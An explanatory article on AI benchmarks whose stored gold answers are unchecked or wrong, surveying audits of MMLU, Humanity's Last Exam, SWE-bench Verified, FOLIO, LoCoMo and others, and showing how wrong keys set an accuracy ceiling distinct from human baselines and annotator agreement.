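# Benchmarks with unverified gold answers: how an accuracy ceiling distorts comparisons between AI models

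## What gold answers are and how they go unchecked

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Most benchmarks store one answer beside each question, which researchers call the gold answer, reference answer or ground truth. "Key" is a shorter term that also covers a stored database query or a set of software tests where those decide the mark. A program called the grader compares the model's output with the key and records a 1 for a match and a 0 otherwise. The model's accuracy is the share of 1s. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by such scores. For example, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leaderboard run by the Icelandic language technology company Miðeind compared 59 models on six benchmarks as of October 2025.

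The phrase "ground truth" can mislead. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, notes that some researchers use it to mean the best available information about the world, while others use it to mean whatever the human or automatic labellers put down. An unchecked gold answer is ground truth only in the second sense.

Comparing a model's output with the key does not reveal whether the key itself is correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which accepts only an output equal to the key. A question whose key marks a correct answer wrong is a wrong-key item. A benchmark that contains such items has an accuracy ceiling, usually below 100%, because even a solver that is always right loses points on them.

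### One question, marked from start to finish

The CNN/Daily Mail reading test of 2015 is an early and well-documented case of gold answers that no person wrote. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, wanted far more reading questions than the few hundred in earlier collections. They gathered about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, whose websites print a few bullet points summarising each article. A program removed one name from a bullet point and asked for the missing name, which became the gold answer. This produced roughly a million questions.

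One article reports that a BBC producer, Oisin Tymon, will not press charges against the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, who had allegedly struck him. The question is "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says," and the gold answer is Oisin Tymon. To stop models from answering from general knowledge, software replaced every name with a numbered marker, so Tymon became ent193 and Clarkson became ent212. The model reads the altered article and question and returns a marker. The grader records a 1 for ent193 and a 0 for anything else. Accuracy is the share of the CNN test set's 3,198 questions that receive a 1. The best single model in mid-2016 scored 73.6%, or about 2,350 matches.

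That score came from Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, who also asked how many of the errors on the missing quarter were due to the models. They read 100 random questions from CNN's development set (the portion researchers use for tuning) and judged 75 answerable. They treated 8 more as "not answerable" because the software that decides which words refer to the same person or thing had made a critical error. The remaining 17 were ambiguous, or so hard that they thought no human could answer with confidence. One of the 8 asks which rapper cancelled a show for a certain organisation, but the software had given that organisation different markers in the question and the article. The stored answer is presumably right, but a reader has no sure way to reach it.

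Chen and colleagues' neural network matched the key on 74 of the 100 questions: 70 of the 75 answerable ones and 4 of the other 25. It therefore missed about a quarter of all the questions but only about 7% of those a person could answer. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 34% for the 25% share of unanswerable questions, and they called their own sorting rough. Even so, *Building Large Machine Reading-Comprehension Datasets using Paragraph Vectors* (2016) cited them for a human level of around 75% and concluded that the test was on its way to being retired. By December 2016 the best systems scored about 76% on both halves of the test, and other researchers had already reused the articles to study summarisation.

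### Degrees of checking

Hermann and colleagues reported only automatic filters, which dropped very long articles and questions whose answer did not appear in the article. Other benchmarks have been prepared with more care, though how much varies widely. Here, a verified key is one that has been confirmed by a formal check or by a competent person other than its author.

Some answer keys are never checked, and others are checked for something other than correctness. MultiWikiQA is a set of questions and answers that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. Crowd workers rated 150 of the Icelandic items for fluency and gave them about 2.68 out of 3. But a fluent answer can be false, and when Ingimundarson and colleagues checked 250 items for validity, they accepted fewer than half.

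Other gold answers are backed only by the word of whoever wrote them. People misread their sources, make arithmetic mistakes, and write down figures that later change, so an answer written by a person still needs checking. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, describe a benchmark of 192 questions, nearly all on Mexican financial regulation. One gold answer gave a tax amount that the authorities had since replaced, so four models that gave the current amount were marked wrong. AI agents caught the error. A review that the team had planned with a former regulator never took place, and the dataset's field for human expert verification reads "false" on every item. Hu and colleagues ask others not to call the benchmark verified.

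A second annotator adds most when they work independently. In *Manual Evaluation Matters*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) had four annotators label each sentence of a test set without seeing the existing labels, so that they wouldn't just approve them. A label was accepted if more than half of the annotators chose it. Otherwise, the researchers decided the label themselves. This last step is called adjudication, and its value depends on how well the adjudicator knows the subject.

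Flaws in a benchmark can get past several reviewers. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project, asks for a code change that fixes it, and grades the change with the project's own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewing each. OpenAI removed every task that any reviewer had flagged as seriously flawed, and kept 500. Yet its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 of the remaining tasks, after at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model kept failing them, so the figure is not an estimate for all 500.

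An executable check runs the key to test whether it works. *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), which tests office agents, re-ran the stored query behind each of its 453 questions about tables and got the stored result every time. This rules out typing errors and stale files, but it cannot show that the query answers the question, since a query that omits a condition returns the same wrong number on every run. Three annotators therefore also read a sample of 200 items and, by majority vote, found every key correct. *EvolveNet* (2026) reports a similar test on 80 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which every stored fix passed the project's tests. That shows the fixes and the tests agree, but the tests may still reject a different fix that is just as good, which is the most common flaw OpenAI found.

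Formal proof is a stricter check, but it covers only what someone has stated formally. In benchmarks that ask for provably correct software, the answer key is a specification. *Vero* (2026) warns that specifications can be impossible to satisfy, or can contradict one another, and still pass both the proof checker's type-checking and a human curator's review. *Vero* therefore lets an AI agent submit a machine-checked proof that the specification is broken.

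A single benchmark can mix all these degrees, so readers can learn little about any one gold answer from a label on the whole set. *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform that generates benchmarks about company data, labels each question "log-verified", "corroborated" or "unverified".

### Where unchecked keys come from

Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% include new items written by hand, 42.6% use data from existing benchmarks, and 31.2% include items generated by language models. The shares overlap because most benchmarks draw on more than one source. Benchmarks end up with unchecked answer keys in at least six ways.

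- Copying from websites, exams or older benchmarks. Some questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, had five options in the original exam. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found cases where the cut to four options had removed the right one.
- Matching against a database, which researchers call distant supervision. A program finds in a database that one person is chief executive of a company and attaches that label to sentences that name both, even if none of the sentences mentions the job. Gao and colleagues found the labels wrong for about 53% of the pairs they checked.
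- Machine translation. In the Icelandic version of the reading test Belebele, one question offers a list of places, and the correct one, Turkey, appears as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Belebele's makers say that human experts did all the translating. Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt it.
- Writing by a language model. MultiWikiQA pairs an article on the Icelandic philosopher Salvör Nordal with a question about the parents of one Sigurjón Nordal, whom the article never mentions. The key names Salvör's parents.
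- Computation by a reference algorithm. SynthCorp gets its answers by running a generated program over a company's tables, and a program that reads an outdated table yields an outdated key, so an automatic audit looks for exactly that.
- A software project's own tests. One SWE-bench task reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The test demands a deprecation warning in exact words that the project's developers settled on later, in a discussion that the model cannot see.

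A machine-made key is one that an algorithm or a model produced by matching, translating, computing or writing answers, and that no person checked. Such keys are sometimes wrong, and they can also favour models that resemble the system that produced them. Errors can also make grading too lenient. A loose item, whose key or tests accept some wrong answers, inflates scores without changing the accuracy ceiling.

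### Three faults that look like a model's mistake

A score of 0 may mean that the model was wrong, but it may also mean that the answer key was wrong, that the question was ambiguous and the key allowed only one reading, or that the grader misread a right answer. Truong and colleagues distinguish these cases. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found all of these faults in MGSM, a benchmark of 250 grade-school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages.

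One English problem asks how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. The German version kept the English answer key, so a model that solves the German problem correctly scores 0. Another problem asks for a length of time without stating that the answer should be in minutes. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 English originals, mostly to remove ambiguities like this.

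The grader did at least as much harm. It deleted commas, treated full stops as decimal points and stripped trailing zeros. French writers often use a full stop to separate thousands, so the grader read 2.000, meaning two thousand, as 2. It read a price of 7,00 as 700. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French under this grader. Reading French numbers properly raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added 8.4 more, which left French 1.2 points behind English. Anyone who took the original scores at face value would have concluded that the model reasons much worse in French.

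A wrong key needs to be replaced, an ambiguous question needs rewording, and a faulty grader needs new code. Once the grader is fixed, the item is sound, meaning that correct answers are accepted and wrong ones rejected. Grader faults are the easiest to overlook, because a reviewer who reads only questions and keys never sees them. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the English source of MGSM, as one public leaderboard had graded them. They found about 30 invalid, about 28 of them because of the grader. In one, the correct total was seven dollars, and the grader marked "$7" correct and "$7.00" wrong. An audit (a systematic re-check of a benchmark's keys) that didn't look at model outputs would have found about two of the 30.

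Ambiguous questions and wrong keys are harder to tell apart. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. One could blame the report for leaving the name out or the tests for requiring it. The choice hardly matters for scoring, because a question counts as a wrong-key item if its key rejects a defensible answer.

When models disagree with the key, the key may still be right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models picked the same answer against the key. An automated verifier found the key wrong in 238 of the cases it checked (23.8%) and right in 653 (65.4%). In the rest, the verifier was uncertain or found both the key and the models' answer wrong. In MexRegQA, by contrast, two models failed the same 16 questions, and the auditing agents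 traced all 16 failures to the benchmark, 13 of them because the passages supplied to the models did not contain the answer.

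## How often gold answers turn out to be wrong

Published error rates for gold answers range from about 2% to about 90%, partly because audits select questions differently. The audits of cybersecurity and Mexican regulation questions both started with questions that models had failed, which produces an error rate far above that of the whole benchmark. The rest of the variation comes from how hard the answers are to check and what the auditors count as an error.

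### MMLU

Researchers have checked MMLU both with random samples and with models as a guide. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), 14 experts re-checked 5,700 randomly chosen questions, 100 from each subject. They judged whether each question and its options were clear, then whether the stored answer was correct. They found faults in 6.49% of the questions, but the rate varied widely by subject. It was 57% in Virology, where one stored answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of the unclear options came from software that had parsed the original exam pages incorrectly. The team released its corrected questions as MMLU-Redux.

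On 1 December 2026 Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted a preprint that uses models to find wrong gold answers. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they put 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all of them. The models' shared answer was right on 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that matched neither the models' answer nor the key.

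One of the 69 asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. The stored answer was that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that the import lowers net exports.

The 63 wrong keys among the 69 flagged questions make up 1.2% of the 5,406 MMLU questions that Yue and Vance tested, and this is an undercount. The MMLU-Redux experts had already corrected 85 keys in that set, but the models unanimously opposed only 34 of them, so this check would have missed the other 51 (60%). Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 known ones gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1%. That is well below 6.49%, but the larger figure also covers badly worded questions and unclear options.

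### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it after leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. Their 2026 paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describes how nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in their own fields. Each question was tested on a panel of leading models before it could go forward. All of the models had to answer incorrectly if the question had an exact answer, and all but one if it was multiple-choice.

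Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions that had passed, mainly to make them precise and suitable for automatic grading. The organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the time they spent at a few minutes per question, which is enough to notice vague wording but not to redo a graduate-level derivation or find the one paper that contradicts an answer.

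FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, checked the stored answers to all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its agent Crow and independent experts compared the answers with published research (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

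The HLE team responded with its own peer review of a biology, chemistry and health subset and found an error rate of about 18%. Most of the gap comes from the counting rule. The 18% figure is based on several reviewers per question, and the rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. The team defends not counting lone dissents by citing cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed, which is a fair objection to treating every such dissent as an error. The team also points out that some questions rest on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't look up. That explains why reviewers disagree, but it also leaves those answers unverified, because nobody else can confirm them.

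The makers estimate an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They ran two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from top US universities solved the questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the student and the question's writer discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the makers removed or revised questions with similar problems, then drew a new sample. If the second sample alone produced the 15.4%, its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 21%. Including the writers in the discussions may have lowered the figure, since people are often reluctant to concede that their own question is wrong.

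Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-checked all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several leading models then attempted the question eight times. In-house experts used both the reviews and the models' attempts to decide whether the question passed. They passed 668 questions as released. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts settled on final versions, which produced 1,143 revised questions. They left the remaining 689 (28%) as uncertain.

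Fewer than 1,143 answer keys were wrong, because some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The re-scoring by Zhai and colleagues can be used to estimate the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full text-only set and 38.04 points on the changed questions alone. If the changed questions account for the whole gain, they make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and two Claude models, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 24% for Qwen3-Max.

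The team changed the question or the answer in 26% of HLE. Some of those changes only repaired notation, so not all of the 26% had wrong gold answers, but the 689 uncertain questions must contain some wrong gold answers too. The corrections may also be circular, because the experts who made them had seen the models' answers, and any gold answer they moved closer to the models' answer automatically raised the scores.

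One correction shows how much judgement it can take to decide that a gold answer is wrong. In speculative decoding, a "draft" model proposes the next words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was a rate below 1, on the grounds that graphics chips use different routines for the two jobs and get slightly different numbers. The revisers changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer, so the question was arguably ambiguous and the answer not plainly wrong.

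Subjects also differ in how often an answer can be judged right or wrong. Among questions that did not pass as released, 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% of those in biology and medicine were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30% of the answers to such questions were valid, but most of the others were undecided.

### Why questions that models fail have worse keys

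HLE would have a high error rate even if its contributors were unusually careful, because its filter keeps only questions that models get wrong, which raises the share of wrong keys. When a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is normally marked wrong, so the question nearly always passes the filter.

Suppose that experts draft 1,000 questions and 50 of them have a wrong key. Call this share *e*, so *e* is 5%. The organisers keep only the questions that a strong model fails. Let *c* be the model's accuracy on the sound items, and let *w* be the rate at which its answers are marked correct on the wrong-key items because they happen to match the mistake. Take *c* = 90% and *w* = 0. The model gets 855 of the 950 sound questions right, and the organisers discard those and keep 95. They also keep all 50 wrong-key items. The finished benchmark has 145 questions, and 34% of its keys are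 wrong. In general:

share of wrong keys after filtering = *e*(1 − *w*) / [*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)]

The share of wrong keys depends heavily on how good the model is. With the same 5% of drafting errors, a model that gets half of the sound questions right leaves a benchmark with 9.5% wrong keys. At 80% accuracy the figure is 21%, and at 95% it is 51%. Using better models as a filter therefore leaves a higher share of wrong keys, unless the drafting improves as well. Agreement with mistaken keys lowers the share only a little, from 34% to 30% if *w* is 20%. Later review helps more, but reviewers who caught half of the 50 wrong keys would still leave 25 among 120 questions, or 21%.

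HLE logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those stumped the models, 3,500 of the 13,000 would be wrong, or 27%, before expert review. This is only a rough illustration, since contributors often revised a question and tried again, and reviewers removed some bad ones. But a contributor revising a question can make the models fail either by making it harder or by introducing a mistake, and the automated check does not distinguish between the two. Prizes of up to $5,000 per question gave contributors an incentive to get their questions accepted.

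*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined disputed answers in VQA v2, an existing collection of questions about photographs that records ten people's answers to each question. It normally counts an official answer as disputed when at most four of the ten people gave it, but it also reports results for a stricter threshold of three. Under the stricter threshold, in a sample of 50,000 questions, the official answer was disputed for 13% of all questions and for 53% of those that every model failed. These figures imply that a question with a disputed answer was about 7.5 times as likely as any other to be failed by every model. A disputed answer need not be wrong, though some look hard to defend as the only one to accept. For example, one official answer is "photoshop", which only one of the ten people gave.

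*Hard or Mislabeled?* also shows that weak filters have a similar effect. VQA-CE, a benchmark built from the same collection, classifies questions as "hard" if no simple rule answers them. Of these hard questions, 34.7% have disputed answers, compared with 9.9% of the rest.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used a model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit three groups of medical questions that twelve models had already answered. The auditor saw each question, its options and its key, but not the models' answers or the question's group, and it had to choose its own answer before judging the key. It found faults in 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed (61%), in 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed (13%), and in none of 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had solved. The blinding makes the comparison between groups convincing, but the 61% is less certain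 because the auditor may share misconceptions with the twelve models and clinicians had not yet reviewed the flagged questions.

### Logic formulas and translated questions

High error rates also occur in benchmarks whose questions were not filtered by whether models got them wrong. FOLIO and MALLS test whether a model can translate an English sentence into first-order logic, a formal notation with symbols for "every" and "some". The gold answer is a formula, and the grader accepts any logically equivalent formula, so a misplaced bracket in the gold answer can make every correct translation fail.

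*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba et al., 2026) found wrong formulas in 117 of the 275 items in FOLIO's validation split (42.5%) and in 42 of the first 100 test items in MALLS, a dataset generated by GPT-4. The creators of MALLS had described its test set as human-checked. Two reviewers with training in logic each examined half of the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, and settled those cases by discussion.

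The reviewers did not count unusual style as an error. For example, some FOLIO formulas treat "school events" as the name of a single thing, which logicians would avoid, but they do so consistently and the reasoning still works. As a control, Brunello and colleagues reviewed 213 formulas from a logic course whose instructors had validated them with an automatic tool. They found no errors, which suggests that they were not simply inclined to find fault.

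Software can detect about a quarter of the FOLIO errors, such as unbalanced brackets or undefined variables. The rest were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. For each story, FOLIO also records whether a conclusion follows from the premises, and a logic solver run on the original formulas gave a different answer 18% of the time. This check is easy to run, but it misses any wrong formula that leaves the answer unchanged.

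Once the reviewers had corrected the formulas in the answer keys, three models scored 11 to 23 points higher on FOLIO and 16 to 20 points higher on MALLS. The strongest of them, Gemma 4, went from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO. Part of the gain came from the corrected list of symbols that the models also received. The reviewers judged that 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences were ambiguous enough to allow more than one defensible formula, but the key contains only one.

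Ingimundarson and colleagues audited twelve Icelandic benchmarks that had been made in different ways. They drew a random sample from each, usually 10% of the items and never more than 250, and three linguists labelled each item as valid, flawed, or incorrect or severely flawed. None of the 250 items sampled from the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a machine-translated test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a text, was valid. Fewer than 10% of the items sampled from machine-translated MMLU were valid, though that sample had only 28 items and the linguists often disagreed. An Icelandic MMLU also keeps any wrong gold answers from the English version, since translating a question doesn't check its answer.

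People translated WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and adapted it to Icelandic. None of 109 items was severely flawed. The quality of the translation process matters too. Two versions of the science test ARC were machine-translated, but 37% of the sampled items were severely flawed in one and 7% in the other, which its makers had localised. Human-made datasets can also pair questions with the wrong answers. In NQiI, a human-made collection that others later turned into a benchmark, a question about the capital of Bolivia comes with a passage and an answer about Kim Jong-un.

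These Icelandic figures don't show how often gold answers are wrong, because the most severe label covers clumsy translations as well as false answers. A model may still understand a clumsily translated question and answer it correctly. Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to separate the two problems in future.

### Error rates compared

The table below gives the error rates and how the auditors chose their questions. The HLE rows need extra care because the benchmark consists of questions that models had failed, so even a random sample contains only such questions. The SWE-bench Verified, cybersecurity and GSM8K rows come from audits described in the previous section.

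| Benchmark | Auditor or source | Questions checked | Rate found | Random or pre-selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | *Are We Done with MMLU?* | 5,700 | 6.49% with any fault | Random, 100 per subject |
| MMLU | Yue and Vance, in EconoTimes | 69 | 91% wrong keys | Pre-selected: twelve models agreed against the key |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse, in Ríos | 321 | About 30% contradicted by papers | Neither: every text-only question in these subjects |
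| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | HLE's makers | Subset | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough | Pre-selected by subject |
| HLE | HLE's makers | 200 per audit | 15.4% expert disagreement | Sample of the whole set |
| HLE | Zhai and colleagues | 2,500 | About 26% with question or answer changed (text-only); 28% uncertain | Neither: every question |
| FOLIO | Brunello and colleagues | 275 | 42.5% wrong formulas | Neither: whole validation split |
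| MALLS | Brunello and colleagues | 100 | 42% wrong formulas | Not random: first 100 test items |
| ARC in Icelandic, two versions | Ingimundarson and colleagues | 112 each | 37% and 7% severely flawed | Random |
| WinoGrande in Icelandic | Ingimundarson and colleagues | 109 | 0% severely flawed | Random |
| VQA v2 | *Hard or Mislabeled?* | 50,000 | 13% disputed (stricter threshold) | Sample of the whole set |
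| VQA v2, failed by every model | *Hard or Mislabeled?* | Part of the 50,000 | 53% disputed (stricter threshold) | Pre-selected |
| Medical questions, missed by twelve models | *From Small to Large* | 107 | 61% faulty, judged by a model | Pre-selected |
| Medical questions, solved by twelve models | *From Small to Large* | 60 | 0% faulty, judged by a model | Random within a pre-selected group |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 | 59.4% materially flawed | Pre-selected: o3 kept failing them |
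| Cybersecurity questions | *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | About 1,000 | 23.8% wrong keys, judged by a model | Pre-selected: half the models agreed against the key |
| GSM8K | Truong and colleagues | 100 | About 2%, leaving out grader faults | Not random: first 100 questions |

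## The accuracy ceiling and what it is not

An error rate for a benchmark's keys converts directly into its accuracy ceiling, the highest score that correct answers can earn.

### From error rate to ceiling

Take a benchmark of *N* questions in which a share *e* have wrong keys. A model answers a fraction *c* of the sound questions correctly, which earns it (1 − *e*)*N* × *c* marks. On the *eN* wrong-key items it earns a mark only when its answer happens to match the key. It does so at the rate *w*, for another *eN* × *w* marks. Dividing the total by *N* gives the score *s*:

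*s* = (1 − *e*)*c* + *e*·*w*

A solver that is always right and never matches a wrong key has *c* = 1 and *w* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*, which is the accuracy ceiling. Yue and Vance's figures imply at least 114 wrong keys among 5,406 MMLU questions, so the ceiling for that set is 97.9% or lower. In FOLIO's validation split, 42.5% of items have wrong formulas, so the ceiling is 57.5%.

The formula also gives a rough value for *w* when a model has one score on the original keys and another on corrected ones. Gemma 4 scored 50.9% on FOLIO's original formulas and 74.2% on the corrected ones. If it was equally accurate on items with sound and wrong original formulas, the 57.5% of items with sound formulas contributed about 43 points (57.5% × 74.2%). The other 8 points then came from matches with wrong formulas, which makes *w* about 19%. The true figure may differ, because the model also received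 a corrected list of symbols for the second run.

Loose items, whose keys accept some wrong answers, need a separate term. If they make up a share *l* of the benchmark and the model passes them at rate *u*, then *s* = (1 − *e* − *l*)*c* + *e*·*w* + *l*·*u*. Loose items also accept right answers, so a solver that is always right has *u* = 1 and still scores 1 − *e*.

The assumption that an always-right solver never matches a wrong key fails for ambiguous questions. Suppose a question asks how long a journey takes without naming a unit, and the key lists only the answer in minutes. The key counts as wrong because it omits a defensible answer in hours, but a solver that chooses between the two units at random matches the key half the time. If such questions make up a share *a* of the benchmark, the ceiling is 1 − *e* + *a*/2. With 4% of keys plainly wrong and another 6% of questions ambiguous,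 *e* is 10% and the ceiling averages 93%. A faultless solver could score anywhere from 90%, if it always chose the unlisted answer, to 96%, if it always chose the listed one.

An even split is only a convenient assumption. When the tests for a software task import a function whose name the task never mentions, the chance of a match is close to zero because countless names are acceptable. When a multiple-choice question has lost its correct option, a solver that must pick one of the four remaining options has a one-in-four chance of matching the key. The ceiling is therefore at least 1 − *e*, and equals it only if every wrong key rejects every correct answer.

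### LoCoMo, a memory test with a ceiling of 93.57%

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which tests whether a chat system can recall facts from long conversations between two people. Language-model agents wrote the conversations and human annotators edited them. The dataset's lead author, posting on GitHub as adymaharana, wrote that the released file keeps only the longest conversations from an earlier set of 50. It has ten conversations, averaging 27 sessions each, according to *AMA* (2026), which describes a memory system tested on LoCoMo.

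The LoCoMo file contains 1,986 questions with stored answers. Most evaluations drop the 446 adversarial questions, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) does, and score systems on the other 1,540. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports that 99 of those 1,540 stored answers (6.43%) are wrong in ways that affect scores. That leaves 1,441 questions on which a correct answer earns the mark, so the accuracy ceiling is 93.57%.

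The errors Penfield Labs describes have different causes. One stored answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker mentions only "this beauty", and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in a stock-photo search string, stored in the data file outside the conversation, so whoever or whatever wrote the key used material that no tested system reads. Editing the conversations for consistency would not have caught this. In another question, a speaker refers on a Thursday to "last Saturday", and the key gives the date of the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that tracks the speakers correctly contradicts the key on those questions, while one that confuses them can score full marks.

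Penfield Labs offers a long-term memory product for AI assistants, so it competes with companies that advertise LoCoMo scores and has an interest in showing that the test is unreliable. But it has published all 99 errors and its scripts, so anyone can check the count. Disputes over individual cases would also change the ceiling only slightly. If a third of the 99 keys turned out to be defensible, it would rise to 95.7%.

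The grader matters more. In published evaluations, GPT-4o mini judges whether a system's answer agrees with the key. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions, and GPT-4o mini accepted 62.81% of these answers. It caught specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, about 89% of the time, but accepted most vague answers that contained none of the requested details.

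A lenient judge also raises the ceiling, since it may accept a correct answer that contradicts a wrong key. If it accepts 11% of such answers, the rate at which it missed specific errors, a system that is always right would score 94.3%. If it accepts 62.81%, the system would score 97.6%. The 93.57% figure therefore assumes that the judge rejects all such answers.

This ceiling also applies only to the 1,540 questions. The ceiling for accuracy on all 1,986 questions is at most 95.0%, because the 99 errors are spread over more questions and any errors among the other 446 would lower it. Scores for a single category need their own ceiling too. LoCoMo has 841 single-hop questions, which need one fact from the conversation, and 96 open-domain questions, which also need outside knowledge. One wrong gold answer lowers the single-hop ceiling by about 0.1 points and the open-domain ceiling by about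 1 point.

### Human baselines and agreement between annotators

A human baseline is the score that people get on the benchmark. People forget things, misread questions and lack specialist knowledge, so their score is usually below the ceiling, but it can also be above it. Yue and Vance's twelve models lost a mark on the question about an imported entertainment system because the key repeats a common misunderstanding of GDP, and a person with the same misunderstanding would have gained that mark. When Maharana et al. reported that models lagged substantially behind people on LoCoMo, they were comparing two scores on an imperfect key, neither of which shows how high a correct solver could score.

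Researchers more often confuse the ceiling with inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which people who label the same items separately give the same label. The usual argument is that a machine cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. The classifier came close to the annotators' agreement on three of the paper's datasets, including the Polish and Slovenian ones, but a gap remained on three others, including the English one.

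Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the idea that annotator agreement limits machine performance to its source. They searched the literature themselves and used a professional search service. They found six papers that stated the limit outright, none of which cited a source for it. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above the annotators' agreement, with a median system score of 0.836 against a median agreement of 0.75.

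One sound counterexample would refute a strict limit, but some of these comparisons are uneven. Most compare a system's F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and omissions, with an agreement figure. That figure may be Cohen's kappa, which is often lower because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the 20 cases are not noise, because agreement and performance rise together across them. This is weak evidence, since easier tasks raise both.

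Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, removed the unevenness by using the same measure for the model and the annotators. They simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes. Each annotator labeled an item positive with a probability that depended on one number attached to the item, so the labels were noisy. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of these labels. Over 100 runs, the model reached an average F1 of 0.67 against each annotator, while the annotators reached 0.58 against each other.

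A model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, because both annotators' labels are noisy and the model's need not be. Suppose each item has two possible labels, and each annotator independently gives the more likely one with probability *p*. Two annotators then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A model that always gives the more likely label agrees with each annotator with probability *p*, which is larger whenever *p* is between one half and 1. If *p* is 80%, the annotators agree with each other on 68% of items, and the model agrees with each of them on 80%.

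Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different biases, made their labels more or less consistent, added noise to the model's own predictions, and withheld from the model a variable that the annotators used. The model's accuracy exceeded the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations, and in the other eight the model lacked the extra variable. Richie and colleagues suggest this may be why the supposed limit looked right for so long, since older language systems missed much of what their annotators could see.

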